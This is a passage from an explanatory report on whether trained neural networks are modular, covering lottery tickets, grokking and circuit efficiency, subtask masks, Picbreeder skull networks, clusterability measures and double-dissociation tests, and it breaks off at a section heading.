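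Reinforcement learning produces a different kind of small subnetwork, made up of the weights it changes. Developers use it after a language model's initial training to make answers that earn a high reward more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared weights before and after this stage in ten models and found that only 5 to 30 per cent had changed. When they repeated the training with only those weights allowed to change, they got the same accuracy and nearly the same final weights.

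This resembles a lottery ticket, since training a small subset of the weights is enough. But the subset works only with all the unchanged weights, so it is a small change to a large network rather than a small circuit. The changes were also spread over nearly all the weight matrices. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the apparent sparsity is partly a result of rounding. Language models often store weights with fewer than three significant digits, so a very small update can leave the stored number unchanged.

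### Tickets and the four properties

Lottery tickets are evidence that a small part of a network can be enough for a task. This is less impressive if the network was much larger than the task required. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, VGG-16 could match its full accuracy with a randomly chosen 17 per cent of its weights, so careful pruning made a difference only below that. ResNet-20, a much smaller network, needed about 80 per cent of its weights when they were chosen at random and about 13 per cent when they were chosen carefully.

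A small ticket isn't necessarily modular. In the LeNet ticket with 3.6 per cent of the weights, each first-layer neuron keeps an average of about 28 of its 784 inputs, and each of the ten outputs keeps about 21 of its 100. If the remaining connections were placed at random, each output would still depend on about half of the first-layer neurons. Changing one of those neurons to improve the recognition of sevens would probably affect several other digits. Real pruned networks aren't random, and researchers have measured whether their neurons form clusters, which can't be determined from the size of a ticket.

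Tickets don't show whether a network reuses its parts either. The mask covers the whole task, and ten separate digit detectors could take up as many weights as a shared set of stroke detectors. Frankle and colleagues cite evidence that tickets found on one vision task also train well on others. That is a form of reuse, but it copies a whole subnetwork into a new training run, while step 3 of the argument requires one part to serve several purposes inside the same network. Masks for individual subtasks are more informative. For example, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* that a small navigation network used only about 1.5 per cent of its weights to tell related tasks apart.

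The parity experiment is the clearest example of a ticket without useful parts. The five neurons form a small group that learns quickly from its starting weights, but getting only some of the secret bits right doesn't improve performance on the task.

The strong form is even less informative about modularity, because the proofs apply to every target network of a given size. If a random network is wide enough to contain the neat solution to the price-tag task, it also contains the version whose reader and adder correct each other's errors. Iterative magnitude pruning doesn't favour the neat version either, since it removes the weights closest to zero, whichever parts they connect.

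## Whether networks reuse a part or learn it again

Step 3 of the argument from search cost requires a trained network to reuse its parts. In the price-tag example, a network with one shared digit reader has the same loss as one with two copies, unless the designers penalise something besides wrong answers. Any preference for sharing must therefore come from such a penalty or from how gradient descent reaches a solution.

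### Gradient from many examples

Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 5,000 sums, each with its own small circuit. Only one training example in 5,000 strengthens any given circuit, and the others may damage it when they change the same weights. Every example strengthens a circuit that answers all 5,000 sums, so that circuit should grow faster and recover sooner when other updates disturb it.

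This advantage depends on how many training examples the circuit helps with, not on whether it would work for new ones. An attention head that stores two answers has the same kind of advantage over two heads that store one each. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose a related mechanism for language models, in which shared gradients lead the model to shared solutions, which also work for new inputs. They report that this helps explain how circuits emerge.

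The comparison assumes, however, that the general circuit already exists. If it forms slowly, the specific circuits may answer nearly every training example correctly before the general circuit has formed, leaving little loss for it to remove.

### Memorising sums and then calculating them

Modular arithmetic is a task where this happens. In addition modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock, so 90 + 10 = 3. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 questions, and researchers can train a small transformer on some of them and test it on the rest. The network often memorises the training questions first and learns to answer the others much later, which researchers call grokking. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical run on division modulo 97. The transformer answered 99 per cent of the training questions correctly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy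 on the other questions stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99 per cent only after about 79,000.

For addition, the late solution is the trigonometric method that Furman's essay cites as evidence. It has three steps:

1. Turn each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/97, and compute the angle's cosine and sine. The whole number *k* is the circuit's frequency.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the sum of the two angles, using cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β* and the matching formula for the sine.
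3. Score each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle that remains, 2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/97.

The correct answer scores 1, the maximum, because the remaining angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Wrapping around takes no extra step, since a full turn returns an angle to its starting point. The same calculation works for all 9,409 questions, so there is no need to memorise a separate entry for each.

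The network usually learns this method several times, with different frequencies. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* followed these overlapping circuits during training. Each can do the addition alone, but a single frequency leaves very little room for error. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, only 0.002 less than the correct answer. Adding a second circuit with *k* = 10 widens the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one to about 0.2, because answers that are close together at one frequency are far apart at the other. To get the same gap from one frequency, the network would have to make its scores about 100 times larger, which takes larger weights. A penalty on large weights can therefore favour several parallel versions of an operation over a single one.

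### Circuit efficiency

Weight decay is a penalty of this kind. It adds a term to the loss that grows with the squares of all the weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (*α*/2) · (sum of squared weights)

where *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use it to explain why the later circuit wins. Even when every training answer is correct, the prediction loss can still fall a little if the network becomes more confident, and larger weights make it more confident. Weight decay pushes the other way. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, the network can lower its total loss by relying on it more, although the training answers don't change.

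The explanation requires three conditions: a general circuit must be available, it must be more efficient than the memorising circuit, and the network must learn it more slowly than it memorises. Varma and colleagues tested these conditions in a simulation that supplied both circuits as ready-made tables and trained only their strengths. When all three conditions held, performance on new questions improved after a delay. When they made the general circuit less efficient, performance never improved. When the network could learn both circuits equally fast, performance improved without a delay.

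The amount of training data matters because memorising another example requires larger weights, while a general circuit can handle it without them. Below some critical number of examples, memorisation is the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues predicted two new effects from this and confirmed both in experiments. A network trained on roughly the critical number of examples improved late and only partially, to 83 per cent accuracy on new questions. A network that had already learned the general solution went back to memorising when they continued its training on a much smaller dataset. So a network can lose a shared circuit if the data no longer make sharing more efficient.

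The losing circuit doesn't always disappear completely. In the simplified model, whether it does depends on how quickly outputs grow as weights grow. Suppose memorising takes twice as large a weight norm (the square root of the sum of squares) as the general circuit for the same confidence. If outputs are proportional to the weights, as in a network with one layer, the mixture with the smallest total norm still gets a fifth of its output from memorisation. If outputs grow with the cube of the weights, as with three layers, that mixture uses no memorisation.

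Weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking. Sheppard and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which grokking occurred without weight decay, and even while the weights were growing. Efficiency also explains only why training favors one circuit over another once the network contains both. If the two circuits use different weights, training can strengthen one and weaken the other while the network keeps giving correct answers.

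Modular arithmetic may also be a special case, because it seems to have only two kinds of solution, memorising the answers or doing the full calculation. In language or vision, a network can probably merge a few narrow circuits into a slightly broader one and repeat this many times. Its performance would then improve smoothly, which would explain why grokking is rare outside modular arithmetic. But the network could also stop merging at any stage, leaving many partly general circuits. So we can't infer from the success of one circuit on modular addition how far networks merge circuits in other tasks.

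### One mask for each subtask

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested for reuse directly. They trained a network, froze its weights and then learned a mask for one subtask at a time. The mask's training rewarded correct answers on the subtask and penalised every weight the mask kept, so the remaining weights were roughly those the subtask needed.

Their first experiment measured specialisation by training a network to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the first and last layers than in between, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When a feedforward network (one that passes information through its layers once) kept only its addition weights, it tended to add the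 numbers even when asked to multiply. The network had learned partly separate weights for the two operations without any instruction to do so.

The second experiment measured reuse. The network had to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, again modulo 100, but each sum had its own inputs and outputs. The two operations were identical, and the feedforward network received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same adder for both. The table shows the percentage of answers it got right with different sets of weights. Random guessing would get 1 per cent right.

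| Weights kept | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Only those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 |
| All except those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 20 | 94 |

The network had learned addition separately for each pair of numbers. If both sums had relied on one adder, removing the weights for the first sum would have ruined the second. The result was even clearer in a recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps and could have reused the same adder for each pair in turn. Without the weights for *a* + *b*, it got 2 per cent of those sums right and all of the others.

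A shared adder would have received gradient from both sums, twice as much as either copy, but this was evidently not enough to make the network share one. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle. To use one adder for both pairs, the network has to bring *c* and *d* to the place where *a* and *b* arrive, in the same format, and send the result to a different output. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving information without changing it, so the same weights have to both move and transform it. Weight decay therefore favors sharing only if the routing takes less weight than a second adder.

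Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse in a language task called SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of moves. They trained networks on all kinds of commands, then learned a mask from a set in which "jump" appeared only by itself, although other verbs appeared in combinations. If the network had one rule for "twice" that it applied to every verb, the mask should have kept everything needed for "jump twice". But the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", and in one of them the mask removed almost half of the final-layer weights for the jump move. The full network had apparently learned some combinations separately.

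Photograph classifiers also had weights that mattered for only one category, although we might expect these networks to share features heavily. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights specific to aeroplanes, accuracy on the other categories hardly changed, but the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. The network seems to have used some features for several categories and others for only one.

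### Tasks with a common interface

In these experiments, sharing depended more on whether subtasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same operation. This may explain why other mask studies found more sharing. In the navigation study by Liu and colleagues, the tasks had the same inputs and actions and differed only in which object to find. Of the weights that remained after masking, 97 to 98 per cent were shared by all the tasks. Most of the task-specific weights were on direct connections from the inputs that specified the target. But the masks had removed only 13 per cent of the weights in one environment and 33 per cent in the other, so some of the shared weights may not have mattered much to any task.

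Liu and colleagues also cite Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), who found that language and vision models often divide tasks among modular subnetworks without explicit guidance. This supports modularity more than the results of Csordás and colleagues do, but the two findings are compatible, because a network can divide a task into parts and still learn a separate copy of a part for each place where it uses that part.

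The best evidence for reuse comes from language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that GPT-2, an early language model, reuses much of the circuit for one task in a related task (described in *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026). They could also change the model's behaviour by altering just four attention heads. Transformers have an advantage in reusing parts because an attention head applies the same weights at every position in a text and passes information between positions. This provides some of the routing that the networks in the double-addition experiment had to learn.

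Wei and colleagues asked whether many separately found circuits can work together. In HuBERT, a model trained on recorded speech, they found 39 circuits, each of which detects one English vowel or consonant. The recordings contained 10,329 syllables from 20 speakers. Combining the circuits' masks worked badly because circuits with more weights dominated the sparser ones, and a connection that one circuit needed could interfere with another.

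Their method therefore adjusts for the difference in density and merges the circuits one weight matrix or group of connections at a time. It keeps a merge only if every circuit's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays within 0.02 of the original. They then combined the merged circuits into a system that transcribes whole syllables, which no single circuit could do. The system was right 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when the circuits ran separately.

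After merging, 99.5 per cent of the matrices and connection groups were shared by at least some circuits, and 30.3 per cent by all the circuits in a group. The merging procedure created this sharing, so the figures are not evidence of extensive reuse. If one circuit uses 2 per cent of the weights in a matrix and another uses a different 2 per cent, the merged matrix contains both sets and counts as shared, although the circuits have no weights in common. The experiment shows that the circuits are compatible, but it does not show that HuBERT had learned common parts for them.

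### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if separate pieces of the network handle the same concept in different contexts, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. In this report's terms, a fractured network fails to reuse its parts, and an entangled one fails to keep them separable. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation".

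Kumar and colleagues' main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that converted a pixel's position into a colour. Users chose parents from 15 pictures at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm then changed the networks' weights and occasionally added neurons or connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. The researchers rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used SGD to train a randomly initialized network with the same architecture to draw the same picture.

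The two networks produced practically identical skulls but differed internally. Drawing each neuron's activation across all pixels as a picture makes the difference easy to see. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the later layers, so one set of weights produces most of both halves. In the SGD network, the two halves don't become symmetric until the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or close one eye, while changing one in the SGD network only distorted the picture.

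Kumar and colleagues found little order in the SGD network even when they used a standard method to look for informative combinations of neurons instead of examining single ones. Changing many weights together in random directions also distorted the SGD skull more than the Picbreeder skull. The result didn't depend on the unusual activation functions in Picbreeder networks, since networks with standard ones were fractured too. Kumar and colleagues published the effects of changing every weight, so readers could check whether they had chosen their examples selectively.

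It is unclear how far results from one picture apply to networks trained on large datasets. The SGD network only had to draw one skull, and a network trained on thousands of different skulls might gain much more from a common mechanism for symmetry. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility and leave the experiment for future work. The Picbreeder users also kept choosing parents whose offspring looked interesting. This would have selected partly for networks that change in orderly ways, which the SGD network's loss did not reward.

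The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3, from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that it used separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 got such questions right, but it could have done so with one procedure or with many that all work.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that searching for a single fixed goal matters more than the choice of algorithm, so they don't blame SGD itself. In an earlier study, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder produced larger networks when it had to reproduce a given picture than when people had discovered the same picture by following their interests. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures, and the resulting skull network fell between the other two. Changing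 a single weight in a skull network evolved this way usually left a recognisable skull, but no weight neatly controlled a feature such as the mouth or the eyes.

### When sharing is worth learning

*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that fragmented solutions are the default, because training usually finds a patchwork first and there is little pressure to unify it once predictions are good enough. Experiments have identified several conditions that can add such pressure.

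Csordás and colleagues trained one network on a series of tasks that all used the same handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently each time. After each task, they froze the weights it had used. They let the first layer start afresh on each new task, so it could learn to undo the shuffling and pass the digits on to the existing later layers. The network still mostly learned new weights while any were free, and shared old ones only once it ran out of space. It was able to reuse old weights, though, because the later layers shared heavily when Csordás and colleagues made old weights much likelier than unused ones to be initially selected for a task.

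Spare capacity can also damage a shared mechanism that already exists. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this by training networks further on only part of a task. In one task, the absolute value function |*x*|, they built a network by hand that handles positive and negative numbers with a shared mechanism, so changing one weight can change the slope on both sides. They then repeatedly trained it on positive numbers alone, first towards a shallower slope and then back to the original one. After 20 rounds, the hand-built network still gave nearly correct answers for negative numbers, while networks trained from scratch by SGD got much worse.

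This worked only if the slope changed in small steps and the new target kept the symmetry. With a saw-tooth target, the hand-built network forgot more than the others. Lehman and Stanley also found that Picbreeder networks forgot less than SGD networks, but forgot more when they had more spare neurons. They suggest that training turned the new neurons into features that fitted the region being trained, without using the shared structure.

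A smaller network is not always more unified. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave networks the sparse wiring of Picbreeder networks but trained the weights by gradient descent, and some symmetric features appeared. They also pruned networks by finding pairs of neurons in the same layer with very similar activations, removing one of each pair and retraining the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features.

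Do and colleagues changed each weight in a network slightly, had an AI model judge whether the picture still showed the same object, and scored the network by the share of weights for which it did. Their pruning method always scored above zero, whereas three standard methods, including the one for finding lottery tickets, scored zero with the same number of weights. The score peaked at a particular depth, which differed from picture to picture. Because the score measures only whether the object stays the same after small changes, it is only indirect evidence that a network reuses its parts.

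Weight decay rewards sharing only indirectly, because separate solutions incur a larger penalty. Sheppard and colleagues penalised irregular activations directly. A second, smaller network tries to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations, and the loss penalises the main network for whatever the second one can't reproduce. With this penalty, networks trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed visibly more regular features. On division modulo 97, adding the best version of the penalty to weight decay made the network generalise about 12 times sooner. Two of the researchers also worked on the skull study. The results suggest that ordinary gradient descent can find more orderly solutions if the loss rewards them, though regular activations don't prove that circuits are shared.

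The order and frequency of training examples may affect whether a network reuses a part. In the ancestry of the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th generations, well before anything that looked like a skull, so later versions could build on it. Kumar and colleagues speculate that language models miss such opportunities because they encounter arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model that needs arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly may develop a separate, cruder version. Picbreeder can't isolate this effect, since its networks also started small and people guided the search. The parity experiments by Minniti and colleagues test the influence of data more cleanly, because task frequencies alone determined whether networks learned most parent tasks or most child tasks first.

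## How separate the parts of ordinary networks are

Even if a network has small, shared parts, an engineer may not be able to change one safely, as with the price-tag reader and adder after they drifted together. To measure how separate the parts are, researchers look for groups of neurons with few strong connections between the groups, or disable a group and see which abilities the network loses. In the experiments below, the training objective did not reward separation.

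### Cutting a network into clusters

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a trained network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the connection between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that joins them. A good division into clusters keeps most of the strength inside the clusters. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how far a division falls short of this:

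n-cut = sum over all clusters of (strength leaving the cluster) / (total strength attached to its neurons)

Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C and D. The connections A–C and B–D have strength 4, and A–D and B–C have strength 1. If we group A with C and B with D, the connections between the two clusters have a total strength of 2. The connection strengths of each cluster's neurons add up to 10, because each of its two neurons has connections of 4 and 1. The n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. If all four connections were equally strong, the n-cut would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that crosses its boundary, which is 20 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

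Finding the best clusters is computationally hard, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method called spectral clustering. Any such search will find some clusters even in random weights. To account for this, they shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again. If the original has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged, since shuffling doesn't change their sizes.

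They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on the MNIST digits and divided each network into 12 clusters. In some runs they used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and in some they removed 90 per cent of the weights at the end. The table shows the average percentage of connection strength that crossed a cluster boundary.

| Training | Trained networks | Shuffled versions |
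|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84 | 85 |
| Dropout | 83 | 86 |
| Pruning | 74 | 77 |
| Dropout and pruning | 70 | 77 |

All five networks of each kind had a lower n-cut than any of their 50 shuffled versions. The results for small pictures of clothes were similar. The effect is therefore reliable but small. Even in the most clustered networks, 70 per cent of the connection strength crossed a boundary between clusters. The percentages depend on the number of clusters. With four clusters instead of 12, the figure for networks trained with dropout and pruning was 46 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for their shuffled versions. With two clusters, the trained networks were no more clustered than the shuffled ones.

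An earlier report on this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found that pruned networks were often more clustered than about 99.7 per cent of random rearrangements of their weights, but described them as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The effect of dropout was surprising, because one might expect a neuron that can't rely on any one input to spread its connections more widely.

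The pattern was less consistent in other networks. With weight decay, only 1 of 10 unpruned networks and 6 of 10 pruned ones had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions. None of 40 small pruned convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in a picture, had an n-cut that low. Six large, published photograph classifiers had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions, but sometimes by very little. In ResNet-50, 34.4 per cent of the strength crossed a boundary, compared with 34.9 per cent after shuffling. Nearly all of this network's clustering therefore came from its architecture and the sizes of its weights, not from how training had arranged them.

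Filan and colleagues also tested what causes the clustering. Networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels could not learn the labels, and were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. With only 3,000 such images, networks trained without dropout memorised them and became about as clustered as networks trained on real digits. Clustering thus seems to come with learning, but memorisation is enough to produce it, so it is not evidence that a network has found reusable steps in a task.

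The task makes some difference. In one experiment, each picture contained two digits side by side. When the network had to give the last digit of their sum, 71 per cent of the strength crossed a boundary, against 77 per cent after shuffling. When the two digits were always the same and the network only had to name that digit, 74 per cent crossed a boundary, against 75 per cent after shuffling. The first task is easier to divide, since the network can read each digit separately before combining them. But with pictures of clothes, the two tasks differed much less.

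### Clusters in a single layer

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measured the absolute separation within one layer at a time. They grouped a layer's inputs and outputs into matching clusters and calculated what share of the squared weights connected neurons in the same cluster. In an ordinary image classifier split into two clusters, this share was about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for clusters chosen at random. They call the clusters "highly enmeshed" because each receives a large part of its input from the other.

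Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 60 per cent with two clusters. With four, it scored 24 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected by chance. Random clusters are an easier baseline to beat than shuffled weights, because clusters chosen by a search can score higher than random ones even when the weights have no structure. The search may therefore explain some of the 10-point advantage over chance with two clusters.

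These results are consistent with those of Filan and colleagues. A network can be more clustered than all its shuffled versions and still have far too many connections between clusters for anyone to study one cluster alone. Step 4 of the argument from search cost depends on the absolute amount of separation.

### Whether clusters have functions

A cluster of strongly connected neurons does not necessarily have its own function. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* tested this in a network trained on pictures of clothes by disabling one cluster's neurons in a single layer at a time. Disabling some clusters had a larger effect than disabling any of 100 random groups of the same size, but disabling many others had little practical effect.

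In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues repeated the test on more networks, comparing each cluster with 19 random groups. Unusually many clusters were very important to accuracy. But the typical cluster was not always more important than a random group, and in one family of image classifiers it was less important.

They also checked whether disabling a cluster harmed performance on some categories of picture much more than others, as it would if the cluster specialised in ships, for example. On average, disabling a cluster spread the damage more evenly across categories than disabling random neurons did. However, in most of the networks, a single artificial image could excite a whole cluster more strongly than it could a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related features.

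These two findings are compatible, because a wheel detector would be useful for several kinds of vehicle. But Hod and colleagues' method doesn't identify what a cluster computes, and they recommend it only for finding groups of neurons that deserve closer study.

### Separate wiring with mixed functions

We could infer function from wiring if sparse connections were enough to make parts specialise. Béna and Goodman (2024), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, tested whether they are, using a network of two modules with 25 neurons each. Each module received a picture of a different digit. The network had to report one module's digit if both digits were odd or both even, and the other module's digit otherwise. A module therefore needed only one bit from its partner, namely whether the partner's digit was odd.

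Béna and Goodman varied the fraction *p* of possible connections between the modules and measured structural modularity with a standard score, *Q*. This compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. For their network,

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

The maximum score is 0.5, when the modules have no connections between them. A score of 0.4 means the network has one in nine of the possible connections between modules, or about 70 of the 625 in each direction. This is very modular by usual standards, but the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections between them were left.

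Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, which gave similar results. They trained a new classifier to read each digit from each module, disabled one module at a time, and checked how strongly each module's activity depended on each digit. The modules specialised most when they had few neurons, few connections to each other and unrelated digits to recognise. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much lower and depended mainly on whether one module was too small to recognise both.

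Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single example. When there were many connections between modules, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange information. A part can therefore be separate at one moment and not at another, which a single score for the weights can't show.

### Double dissociation

Disabling a part of a network tests its function more directly than examining its connections, but a single test can mislead. Suppose disabling some neurons ruins a network's addition but leaves its comparison intact. Those neurons may be specialised for addition, or addition may just be harder, so that any damage affects it more. A double dissociation, in which disabling one part harms addition but not comparison and disabling another harms comparison but not addition, rules out the second explanation.

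Neuroscientists treat double dissociation as the standard test for separate functions in the brain, but Béna and Goodman cite work showing that it can lead to wrong conclusions about causes. The video-game experiment on the microprocessor illustrates part of the problem, since a transistor that only one game needs is not necessarily specialized for that game.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, score double dissociations with an index. It equals the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose disabling part A lowers accuracy by 60 points on task A and 10 on task B, while disabling part B lowers it by 5 points on task A and 50 on task B. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

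### Looking for parts at three levels

The parts in this test can be directions in the space of activations as well as groups of neurons. Suppose a network uses a quantity *a* for one task and *b* for another, but one neuron's activation is *a* + *b* and a second neuron's is *a* − *b*. Disabling either neuron harms both tasks. But *a* and *b* lie along perpendicular directions in the plane of the two activations, so if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis depends only on *a* and the other only on *b*. We can then remove either quantity alone.

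If the activations are instead *a* + *b* and *b*, a rotation can't separate *a* and *b*, because their directions are 45 degrees apart and a rotation doesn't change the angle between them. A general linear map can separate them because it can also stretch and slant the axes. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives *a*, and the second activation is already *b*.

Saha and colleagues therefore looked for parts among the neurons themselves, after a rotation, and after a linear map that could stretch some directions only a limited amount more than others. In each case, they divided a layer's activity into one part for each of two tasks and a remainder. They fitted the rotation or map so that a simple readout could get each task's answer from that task's part alone. Then they ran the network with one part set to zero at every time step.

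Their main test used recurrent networks of 256 neurons, each trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They chose two tasks with no computation in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They compared two activation functions. Softplus is a smooth version of the function that replaces negative totals with zero, and tanh squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1. The table gives the dissociation index.

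| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, 30 per cent of neurons were much more active in one task than in the other, but disabling the neurons that seemed specialised did not separate the tasks at all. A more thorough search for the right neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Someone who studied this network neuron by neuron would wrongly conclude that it had no separate parts, because the parts lay along other directions.

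These scores depend on how well the fitting worked. Every rotation is also a bounded linear map, so the best map can't score lower than the best rotation, but for softplus the fitted map scored slightly lower than the fitted rotation. A low score may therefore mean only that the fitting missed a better division.

In a second experiment, ten tanh networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Dividing the neurons or rotating the axes gave scores close to zero, while a linear map gave about 0.28, which is most of what was possible. The score could hardly exceed 0.37, because the intact networks were only 87 per cent accurate and guessing gives 50 per cent. Removing the motion part reduced accuracy on motion to 51 per cent and on colour only to 84 per cent.

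Removing the remainder reduced accuracy on both tasks to 72 per cent, so the networks also relied on activity that belonged to neither part. In the same networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions from which they could predict the motion or the colour fairly well, but removing one of these directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. As with some of the quiet features, the information was readable, but the networks didn't depend on it in that form.

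### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate parts in pretrained vision and language models, but tested them by retrieval rather than by disabling anything. For vision, they used photographs redrawn in the styles of different paintings, and fitted one part to a picture's content and another to its style. They then retrieved the pictures closest to a test picture according to each part.

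Dividing the neurons of Swin-Base, a vision transformer, barely separated style from content, and both parts found about the same number of pictures with a matching style. After a rotation, the style part found 7 times as many as the content part, and after a linear map, 16 times as many. Most other vision models followed the same pattern. The main exception was the ResNet family, in which even a linear map gave little separation.

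For language, the two properties were grammar and meaning. Dividing the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, again gave no separation. After a linear map was applied, the meaning part was 95 per cent less successful than the grammar part at finding a sentence with the same grammatical structure, and the grammar part was 79 per cent less successful than the meaning part at finding a paraphrase. Saha and colleagues point out that paraphrases often share words, which makes them easier to find.

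Retrieval shows that a linear map can separate the two properties in a layer, but not that the model could still recognise objects without the style part or understand a sentence without the grammar part. Saha and colleagues propose testing this next. So far, their only evidence that one part can work without the other comes from the small recurrent networks.

### Could the map create the parts?

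A linear map of 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so it might separate two functions that the network itself does not keep apart. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test this:

- **Random maps:** in the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amounts of stretching had an average index of 0.001, compared with 0.26 for the fitted maps.
- **Shuffled answers:** maps fitted to shuffled answers for the same networks scored 0.01. In Swin-Base, maps fitted to random content and style labels gave almost no separation.
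- **Overlapping tasks:** no map separated two tasks that required much of the same computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay. The best score for such pairs was 0.05.

The random maps are a weak control, since a random direction is unlikely to match anything the network uses. The shuffled answers are a stronger control because the fitting had the same freedom and still found nothing. The overlapping tasks show that fitting can fail even when the labels are correct. They also illustrate how two of the four properties can conflict, since removing a part that both tasks use would harm both. But the failed fit alone doesn't prove that the tasks share a circuit.

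The controls make it unlikely that the method finds separation where there is none, but they don't show whether each part it finds functions as a unit in the network. If a layer represents two properties along different directions, some linear map will always give each property its own coordinates, and the limit on stretching excludes only directions that are nearly the same. That limit was loose in some of the experiments with pictures, where the fitted map stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, although the separation didn't depend on such extreme maps.

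Researchers also have to name two functions in advance and supply labelled examples of each. When fitting the map to the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues kept the version with the largest estimated effects on the intended tasks, but they calculated the final scores on new trials. The 0.47 for tanh is the best result among the settings they tried. The experiments show that someone who knows what to look for can often find a separable part, which is a weaker result than finding a network's parts without knowing its functions.

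### What search cost predicts

We can't predict which neurons hold a part from the cost of search alone. A part can lower the loss just as much when it uses ten directions spread across all 256 neurons as when it has ten neurons to itself.

The comparison between softplus and tanh supports this. Both kinds of network learned the same 11 tasks with the same training method and exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on each. Only the softplus network kept the two tasks in separate neurons. The difference came from the activation function, which plays no role in the counting argument.

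The argument doesn't predict separable directions either, since parts that overlap can correct for each other as the price-tag reader and adder did.

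## Many small circuits in the same neurons

A network can consist of small circuits even if none of its neurons has a single function. If it contains more circuits than neurons, each neuron has to take part in several circuits, so its activity reflects a mixture of them. Because superposition can apply to circuits as well as features, many researchers keep looking for small circuits in networks whose individual neurons are hard to interpret.

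### Three features in two neurons

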